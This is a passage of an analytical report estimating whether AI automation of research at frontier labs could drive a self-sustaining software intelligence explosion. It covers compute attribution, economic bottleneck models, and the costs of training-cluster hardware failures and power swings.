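| 2 times as high | 1.6× | 78% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5× | 81% |
| 4 times as high | 1.3× | 85% |

Tadepalli also finds that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If labor and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, the share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. But these are shares of the acceleration that AI and compute produced together. If METR's 80% includes the effect of compute, a 2.5-fold rise in cost means AI accounts for 80% of that 80%, or 64% of the whole acceleration.

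Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For this to give AI 80% of the combined credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions an AI company makes. A larger exponent on labor would also raise AI's share of the credit, but companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests an exponent below 0.55 and so an even larger share for compute.

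#### Did Anthropic have the chips?

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a count of its chips. To explain an acceleration, research compute must have risen above its old trend, because Anthropic's spending on compute was already growing about fourfold a year and the old pace of progress reflected that growth.

Anthropic could have freed only a limited amount of compute for experiments by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R&D took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025, so even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether, R&D compute would have risen by only two thirds. Cutting back on final training runs could have freed somewhat more for experiments. A rise of 2.5 times or more would also have required total compute to grow faster than its old trend.

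If research compute did rise by two thirds above trend, then by Greenblatt's formula, labor would have to speed up by a factor of about 3.5 to double overall progress, and 75% of the combined credit would go to AI. The required factor would be 5.3 with no extra compute, and 2.5 if labor and compute rose equally. Tadepalli's argument therefore weakens both Cotra's inference and METR's attribution, since researchers need not be ten times faster if they also have more machines.

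#### Credit for a joint effort

METR and Tadepalli may agree on the facts. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effects of additional compute because that compute became useful only once AI arrived. On this view, without AI Anthropic would have had neither the faster researchers nor the reason to buy them more chips, so AI deserves credit for both. That is a reasonable way to judge how much AI has changed Anthropic, but it is a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would have to speed up research without more chips.

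The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI automating research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company has told investors that it may cross it imminently. If nearly half of the acceleration came from research compute, it would be harder to judge whether the second condition was met.

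### The same speed-up without more chips

Anthropic's stock of chips was never constant, so the effect of AI with a constant stock has to be calculated from the formula. The table compares three explanations of a doubling in overall progress. For each, it shows what remains after removing the extra research compute, and then after also removing the growth in training compute.

| | Labor alone sped up | Some extra research compute | Labor and research compute rose equally |
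|---|---|---|---|
| Labor acceleration | 5.3× | 3.5× | 2.5× |
| Research compute relative to old trend | 1× | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Overall progress | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Without the extra research compute | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Without growth in training compute either | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.1× |

The same observed doubling could therefore mean that, without growth in training runs, AI would have sped up progress by two thirds or hardly at all. Even the lowest figure assumes that labor can partly replace compute. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both, faster researchers would not have sped up software progress without more machines. METR's result is evidence that the loop can accelerate while its supply of chips is growing, but it does not rule out that the loop would never accelerate with a fixed supply.

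The last row still lets research compute grow along its old trend. Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's formula that tripling compute every year multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year, whatever AI does. A company with a fixed stock of compute would lose that growth. To replace it, the labor acceleration would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year, in addition to any growth needed for progress to speed up. That may be possible for a while. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about four in a March survey and about 12 in November, although the November figure is informal and may not measure the same thing.

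METR's figures are also weak evidence about how high a ceiling might be. Even at a tenfold labor acceleration, a loop with a ceiling and one without can differ too little to distinguish, given METR's wide confidence interval. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, and a large population of automated researchers would be a much larger change.

The dispute matters for policy because Tadepalli sees compute's role as a reason for regulations that restrict it. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving a company's research compute would immediately slow its software progress by 27%. The slowdown would be 19% if compute's exponent were 0.3 and 38% if it were 0.7. These figures don't depend on how much of the past acceleration came from AI, but that share does affect how quickly a company could make up the loss with faster researchers.

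## How the weakest input can set the pace

Greenblatt's formula treats labor and compute as two totals, but research is a series of steps, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others. A company with superb automated programmers may still have to wait for people to review the code or for a training run to finish. Steps like these can be weak links, which are inputs or tasks whose poor performance holds down the output of the whole process. The size of the effect depends on how the steps combine.

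### When quality multiplies

The best-known model comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The O-rings were rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the seals malfunctioned at a low temperature. In Kremer's model, a product requires several tasks. The quality q of a worker is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after the worker has done a task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital,

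output = maximum output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the quality levels of ten steps multiply, ten steps at 99% give about 90% of the maximum output. If one step falls to 50%, output falls to 46%. Perfecting the other nine would then raise output only to 50%, while restoring the weak step to 99% would almost double it.

Extra workers cannot make up for poor ones within such a chain. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. But a firm can repeat the whole process, which helps if it can easily tell which attempts failed. If automated researchers have a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, about 35% of their attempts succeed, so each success takes about 2.9 attempts on average. At 99% per step, it takes about 1.1. Unreliable researchers therefore need more machine time for the same result, which adds to the demand for physical infrastructure.

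A company can easily repeat a small experiment, but not a three-month training run. Kremer also considers processes whose steps happen in order, so that a late mistake destroys the work of all the earlier steps. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. An AI company has a similar reason to keep its best people on the final training run long after it has automated the earlier experiments.

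### Scarce inputs and slow steps

A strict bottleneck is more severe than the O-ring model, because output equals the amount of the scarcest input. If every experiment needs one researcher and one chip, a laboratory with 100 researchers and 60 chips runs 60 experiments, and hiring more researchers doesn't increase that number. In the O-ring model, by contrast, a 1% improvement in the quality of any step raises output by 1%, however bad the weakest step is.

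Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, concerns time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before,

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

When AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. When it does that 90% a hundred times faster, the job goes 9.2 times faster. The total speed-up stays below 10 because the other 10% still takes as long as before.

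*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) uses a CES function, which can vary how strongly a weak link limits output. The table applies this function to an invented case with ten equally important inputs, one of which is a tenth as plentiful as each of the others. Output would be 1 if the scarce input were as plentiful as the rest.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with one scarce input | Output if the other nine become unlimited |
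|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, unlimited improvement in nine of the ten inputs raises output by only 2%. When σ is 0.5, the same improvement nearly doubles output. Jones found that complementarity often has a smaller effect than one might expect, because firms can usually substitute one input for another. A sock factory in a rich country can get around most supply problems, but in a poor country a shortage of yarn, spare parts or electricity can put it out of business.

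### From slow industries to automated research

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. The same can happen inside a research project. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of review. If coding becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, and review takes up 71% of the time. Making coding ten times faster again saves only about seven more hours.

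In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's observation to AI. They argued that work that is essential and hard to improve limits growth, however well the economy does everything else. They also showed that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure this using American data since 1950. They set σ at 0.3 and asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each industry and when, a measurement they call heroic. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the private sector's later productivity growth would not have happened, even though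 the machines already in use would have kept improving.

They apply the same logic to AI. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18% at σ = 0.3 but would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

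The 18% figure applies if the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing to the remaining tasks. If they all moved to those tasks and were just as productive there, the same formula would give a gain of about 78%. A research company can probably move people more easily than a whole economy can, since a programmer whose work has been automated may be able to design experiments.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth under different speeds of automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts improving like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, the economy looks the same for 75 years whether the last 3% of tasks are eventually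 automated, and so only delay faster growth, or are never automated, and so cap it.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in this model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also lacks a separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and a stock of digital workers that could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

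### What people do with the time they save

Automation can also strengthen the weak links that remain. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb multiply task qualities together, as Kremer does, but have each worker divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give the others more attention and do them better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer handles routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

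In a ten-step process where people do every step at 90% quality, output is 35% of the maximum. If AI then takes over five steps and does them exactly as well as people did, people have twice as long for each remaining step. If the extra time cuts their error rate from 10% to 5%, output rises to 46%. This gain disappears if the company uses the saved time to employ fewer people.

Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may do best by adopting several tools at once, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Research progress could then come in jumps. A company might gain little from automating coding until it can also automate testing, and then gain a lot. A period with little acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the next round of automation will also bring little.

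### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli turns similar ingredients into a test for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips and of human researchers is fixed. The level of AI technology, A, grows according to

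dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output, λ allows for duplicated work, δ sets the scale, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology helps research in two ways. It raises efficiency, the research work that one unit of compute does on automated tasks, in proportion to A^η. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, in proportion to A^(−μ). An explosion requires that both of these exceed 1:

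efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the maximum research output that human-only tasks allow. If either number is below 1, each round of research eventually brings less than the next round requires, and growth slows.

The table shows why a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. It uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61 and gives research output as a multiple of what people alone would produce.

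| AI labor relative to human labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 206 | 959 |

Down the first column, AI labor grows a thousandfold but output less than triples, because people still have to do half the tasks. This is the Baumol effect again. Along the top row, AI becomes able to do almost every task, but output does not change, because a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks and total output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labor. A fixed stock of chips can run more automated researchers only if efficiency improves.

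The formula also shows how much substitution between tasks can raise the limit set by Amdahl's law. At σ = 0, unlimited AI labor on 90% of the tasks raises output at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the limit is the 370-fold increase given earlier, because a great deal of extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the scarcity of work on the others.

#### The estimates

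Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns to research by comparing the growth of AI efficiency with the growth of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, based on four pooled published estimates, while the staff of leading AI companies grew a little under 2.4-fold. This gives an estimated return of 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs.

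For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The lengths of METR's test tasks then suggest how much work each doubling automates. On the central estimate, it removes about 60% of whatever work only people could do before. Random draws from plausible ranges for all the inputs gave these results:

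| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of 200,000 draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only efficiency fell short of 1 in 37% of the draws, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. That result is more robust than the 49% of draws in which neither fell short, because it does not depend on whether either number lands just above or just below 1.

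Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and nobody has shown that the values within them are as likely as the chosen distributions imply. Much of the evidence is also noisy and describes past AI development. One of the four efficiency estimates counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, and puts them at about 9% a year. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of about 0.1 and almost rule out an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

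The model also assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, so it does not describe fully automated research. It treats an AI system with better judgment than any human researcher as merely more efficient.

#### The missing experiments

Because Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute, a laboratory could meet both conditions and still have too few chips to test its ideas.

Greenblatt's exponents give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the number of useful experiments stays constant and labor has an exponent of 0.55. Both returns are then multiplied by 0.55. Capability returns fall to about 1.9, still above the threshold, but efficiency returns fall to 0.59. Under those assumptions, the central estimate changes from a loop that barely sustains itself to one that clearly does not. The correction would be unnecessary if better algorithms reduced the compute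 needed for experiments at the same rate as the compute needed for thinking.

### The case that the loop loses strength

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Lambert doubts the three conditions for a runaway loop: that models keep producing better models, that each round brings larger gains than the last, and that no friction builds up along the way. AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training) to the last 1% to 3% of performance. Adding agents and compute also brings more repetition and waste.

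Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Growth models already include this obstacle. Tadepalli's equation represents it as β, and represents repetition among agents as a λ below 1. Both lower the efficiency returns, whose central estimate of 1.07 comes from years when ideas were already getting harder to find. These two effects are a reason for caution only if they get worse as agents multiply, which the historical data could not show. Lambert's point about narrow skills is different because it implies that AI can do a smaller share of research than benchmark scores suggest.

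Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that on the best current data, the AI research feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Progress keeps getting harder, maintaining its pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that the skeptics could be wrong again.

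Naam's figure and Tadepalli's 1.07 seem to conflict, but both could be right if they describe different stages of the loop. Suppose AI supplies a fifth of all research labor and can do at least a fifth of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research output is then the sum of human and AI labor, so a 1% gain in AI's efficiency raises output by only 0.2%. The loop has a fifth of its eventual strength, about 0.21, and would have to be almost five times stronger to sustain itself. If AI supplied nearly all the labor and could do nearly all the tasks, the same efficiency progress would be just enough to sustain the loop.

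Naam published the essay in September 2026 and counted the lack of visible acceleration as evidence. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which weakens that part of the argument. The finding does not refute the rest, because a company can double its pace once, with help from extra chips, and still have a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

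### Whether weak links last

The usual reply to such arguments is that companies notice bottlenecks and work on them. Coey objects to the economists' model on the grounds that an improvement helps most at the step that holds everything else up. People whose other work AI has taken over can also move to that step. For one researcher METR interviewed at Anthropic, the bottleneck had already moved from code to ideas and compute. This shift helps if the new bottleneck is easier to improve than the old one, but companies tend to fix the easier ones first.

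Companies can also redesign the work so that a weak step matters less. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gains from automation depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. If AI and people alternate over ten steps, the work passes between them nine times, but if AI does the first five, it passes only once and people have a single result to check. A laboratory could rearrange its research this way without better AI, though an early mistake may go unnoticed for longer.

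Another reply is that weak links become rarer as AI learns to do longer and harder tasks. Tadepalli's capability estimate supports this. Even if each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of the range, capability returns would be about 1.4 with the other parameters at their central values, still above the threshold. The estimate is limited because METR's tasks have clear goals and known solutions. Research also includes work that such tests leave out, and this may be the last work that people still do.

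*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that tested AI agents on this kind of work. The agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at almost everything else. They made little use of feedback and kept going after an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio adds that many agents are copies of the same model and tend to converge on similar ideas. This undermines the assumption in Kremer's model that workers' mistakes are independent. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the programmer will miss the same bugs, so adding copies to check the work may achieve little.

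### Human links and physical links

Many of the weak links in these arguments are tasks that people do, such as choosing the questions, reviewing the code and deciding when to abandon a project. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about science in general: computers can do the calculations very quickly, but someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. These limits exist because AI cannot yet do some tasks well or companies do not yet trust it to do them, so better models can remove them without new chips. Some may remain if companies or governments insist that a person approve each new model.

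The physical inputs are the machines that run automated researchers, the machines that run their experiments, and the time a training run takes. Extra researchers can use these inputs more efficiently but cannot replace them entirely. The earlier example, in which a three-month training run kept a company from releasing models more than four times as often, illustrates Amdahl's law, with the training run as the slow step.

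Automating a human task often increases demand for a physical input. When AI takes over code review, the work no longer waits for a person, but it needs inference compute. A laboratory that moves a tenth of its chips from experiments to AI review still gains if human review was causing long delays, or if better review prevents enough failed runs. But if its stock of chips is fixed, each further task it gives to AI leaves fewer chips for the others, and its main constraint can shift from a shortage of good reviewers to a shortage of chips.

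## Hardware failures, power interruptions and agent errors

A company never gets full use of its chips, because something in a large cluster is always broken. The problem is worst in final training runs and near-frontier experiments, where thousands of chips work on one calculation. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, then the chips combine their results and update the model before the next step begins. If one chip fails, the rest have to wait. The company normally replaces the faulty machine and restarts the whole job from the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and a record of how far it had got through the training data.

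### Failures in larger clusters

If parts fail independently, a job on twice as many chips fails twice as often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper about the software that moves data between chips, gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so a cluster with 100,000 such links would probably have its first failure within half an hour.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in 11 months of records from two of Meta's clusters. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers in use, and each server held eight GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs (2,048 servers) would fail about once every 1.8 hours, and a job on 131,072 GPUs about once every 14 minutes. Both figures are projections, since the team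 could check its predictions only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. Within a year, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 a day per 1,000 servers, partly because of a faulty driver and a few servers with bad network links.

Meta's large training runs have been more reliable than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Planned maintenance and updates caused 47. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours, or about 3.8 times a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job was twice as large but stopped only slightly more often, and it lost 3% to 5%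 of its time.

The improvement did not carry over to 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per GPU, the time would be 50 minutes. Newer hardware or the links between several buildings might explain the difference. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes for a cluster of this size.

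### The cost of saving and restarting

A job that rarely saves its progress has to repeat a lot of work after each failure, while one that saves constantly has little time left for training. A standard rule balances the two:

best interval between saves ≈ √(2 × time per save × time between failures)

On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so the job repeats half an interval of work. The interval that wastes the least time is the one at which the job spends as much time repeating work as saving.

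If each save takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work each take about 5% of the time, for a total loss of about 10%. With six times as many chips, failures come every half hour, the best interval falls to about eight minutes, and the loss rises to about 26%. This is a 2.4-fold increase because the loss grows with the square root of the number of chips.

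This calculation leaves out restart time, which grows in proportion to the number of failures. A restart takes up to ten minutes on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster. Ten-minute restarts would add a loss of 6% when failures come every three hours and 33% when they come every half hour, bringing the total losses to about 16% and 59%. Six times as many chips would then do only about three times as much work.

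Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Meta needed 17 seconds to set up the connections between 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Even if restart time stayed constant, a job would gain nothing from more chips once restarts took up half of its time. Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs are past that point, since restarts take ten of every 18 minutes and leave 44% of the time for training. This would limit the size of a training run if every failure had to stop every chip.

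### Training through a failure

Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with thousands of GPUs and its own full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The others continue, and the repaired group copies the current model from them and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. A run that needs 72 days of useful training would take 90 days instead of 164. The evidence that this method does not harm the finished model is weaker, because it comes from experiments with only 256 GPUs.

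Companies can also save faster, restart faster or prevent failures. The table shows how each change would affect the job above, which has one-minute saves, ten-minute restarts and a failure every half hour. The totals are simple sums of the losses, so the larger ones are rough.

| Change | Saving and repeated work | Restarts | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 33% | 59% |
| Saves take 5 seconds | 7% | 33% | 41% |
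| Restarts take 3 minutes | 26% | 10% | 36% |
| Half as many failures | 18% | 17% | 35% |
| All three | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Spare machines speed up restarts. Without them, Meta's job had to return all its GPUs and request new ones, which could take five minutes. The much smaller project behind *LLM360 K2* (2025) kept four servers in reserve alongside the 60 it was using, so about 6% of its machines were idle.

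The best way to prevent failures is often to find the few machines that cause many of them. In the larger of Meta's two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 such servers, which were 1.2% of the total but affected 13% of daily jobs. Detecting bad servers in both clusters cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of keeping the others waiting during a search for the exact fault (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), this system kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

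Some faults are harder to find because the chip keeps running but produces wrong numbers. Meta traced 37 interruptions of its 32,000-GPU job to such errors on seven servers, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such an error occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Spare machines do not help until someone knows which machine to replace, and the faulty one may damage the model in the meantime.

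Clusters far above 100,000 GPUs may have to do some of their work more than once. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs in which several groups hold the same data, so the job can lose a server without stopping. Training took 40% to 50% less time than with ordinary duplication, but it still needed two to three times as much computation as a job without duplication. A company that doubled its cluster under these conditions could need most of the new chips to protect against failures.

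Better reliability makes a fixed stock of chips more productive, but the gain is limited. Raising useful time from 44% to 80% has the same effect as having 1.8 times as many chips. After that, even perfect hardware would add only another 25%.

### What an interruption costs

A ten-minute stall on 100,000 chips wastes about 17,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, roughly the price in the TasteVal experiments, that costs about $42,000, enough for more than 400 of TasteVal's 40-hour research attempts. With a failure every 18 minutes, the stalls cost over $3 million a day. The delay may matter more than the money, because if the final run takes 164 days instead of 90, the company waits 74 more days for the better automated researchers the new model would provide.

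Most experiments are much less exposed to hardware failures. In Meta's research clusters, over 90% of jobs used less than one full server. In the larger cluster, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs were mostly large and accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. Each copy of an automated researcher also needs only a small part of a cluster, so one broken chip stops only a few copies.

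A large job's failure can still interrupt small experiments, because the large job usually has priority when it restarts. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their machines 548 times. In the larger cluster, such displacement accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures. A laboratory that runs many small experiments alongside one large training run would face the same problem unless it ran them on separate machines.

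### Power that rises and falls together

Synchronized training also makes electricity demand uneven. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power use together as they alternate between calculating and waiting for data or a checkpoint. The largest training sites use hundreds of megawatts or more, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that swings on this scale can overload local equipment and wear out power plants' turbine shafts. Spreading one job across several sites does not solve the problem, because the sites' demand still rises and falls together, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out.

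Operators can smooth these swings at some cost. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that makes chips do meaningless work during the pauses. The program can draw almost 800 watts per chip, and it completely removed the swings in a large training cluster, but the electricity it uses produces no research. *EasyRider* (2026) instead proposes a new power supply for each rack of servers. With this supply, if the rack's power use suddenly drops by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

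Grid operators limit how abruptly large users may change their demand. *EasyRider* reports that some proposed data centers have recently failed to get approval because training could destabilize the grid. These failures can delay new chips for AI research or rule out a site, but they don't interrupt existing work.

Interruptions can also start on the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) refers to events in which data centers disconnected during a disturbance, and the sudden loss and return of their demand caused large changes in frequency and voltage. A disconnected data center depends on batteries and generators, but training needs much less from them than a hospital would. If saving a checkpoint takes a minute, a few minutes of battery power are enough, and the company loses time to the outage and restart but no finished work.

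Data centers lose relatively little computing time to planned reductions in power, known as curtailment. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their demand in a grid emergency. A cluster that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose 1.1% of its time, far less than a 100,000-GPU job loses to hardware failures. A full shutdown may not be necessary, since *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) cites a field test in which AI data centers used less power at peak times without reducing the quality of their service. For existing data centers, unreliable power therefore slows the loop only a little compared with limits on how much power they can get.

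### Whether automated researchers can supply reliability

Much of the work of keeping a cluster running is software engineering, which AI systems do well and which needs little research compute. Meta's engineers tested their recovery software on ordinary processors that imitated a 100,000-GPU cluster. They found a coordination step that took nine seconds and cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. In another test, Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, and its diagnostic program identified the responsible server in 97.8% of cases. Automated researchers could do more such work without waiting for chips.

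It is less clear how much of this work agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

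Agents' success rates also depend on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring helps a company notice a failing run sooner. Building a system like Meta's, which keeps training through a failure, is probably more similar to writing code to run and serve models.

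Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. When surveyed about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep them. If those two losses would slow research equally, the exponent on compute in Greenblatt's formula would have to be about 0.59 instead of 0.45. This evidence is weak because nobody had to make the choice, but it suggests that researchers with good agents still consider compute the scarcer input.

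### How agents' errors add up

An agent that works well for an hour may still be unreliable over a week. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

The half-life is the agent's time horizon as METR defines it, so the half-life and the task length are both measured in human working time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task and about a 3% chance of completing a five-day task. The model fits a task with many steps that fails if any step fails, as in Kremer's O-ring model.

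High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. In this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take about seven minutes.

OpenAI's figures show a slower decline. If typical tasks in its two groups take three and six hours, a constant failure rate predicts that October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would fall to 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 35%. For March, it predicts 5% on the longer tasks, and OpenAI reports 13%. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that agents' failure rates fall as a task continues. In Hamilton's version, the exponent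 in the formula is (task length / half-life)^k, with k around 0.6 for AI agents. This version predicts 31% for October and 11% for March, close to what OpenAI reports.

The revised model predicts higher success rates on long tasks but lower ones on short tasks. With k at 0.6, an agent with a half-life of eight hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 25 seconds. Ord considers such estimates deeply uncertain, because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a 99% limit 20 times higher.

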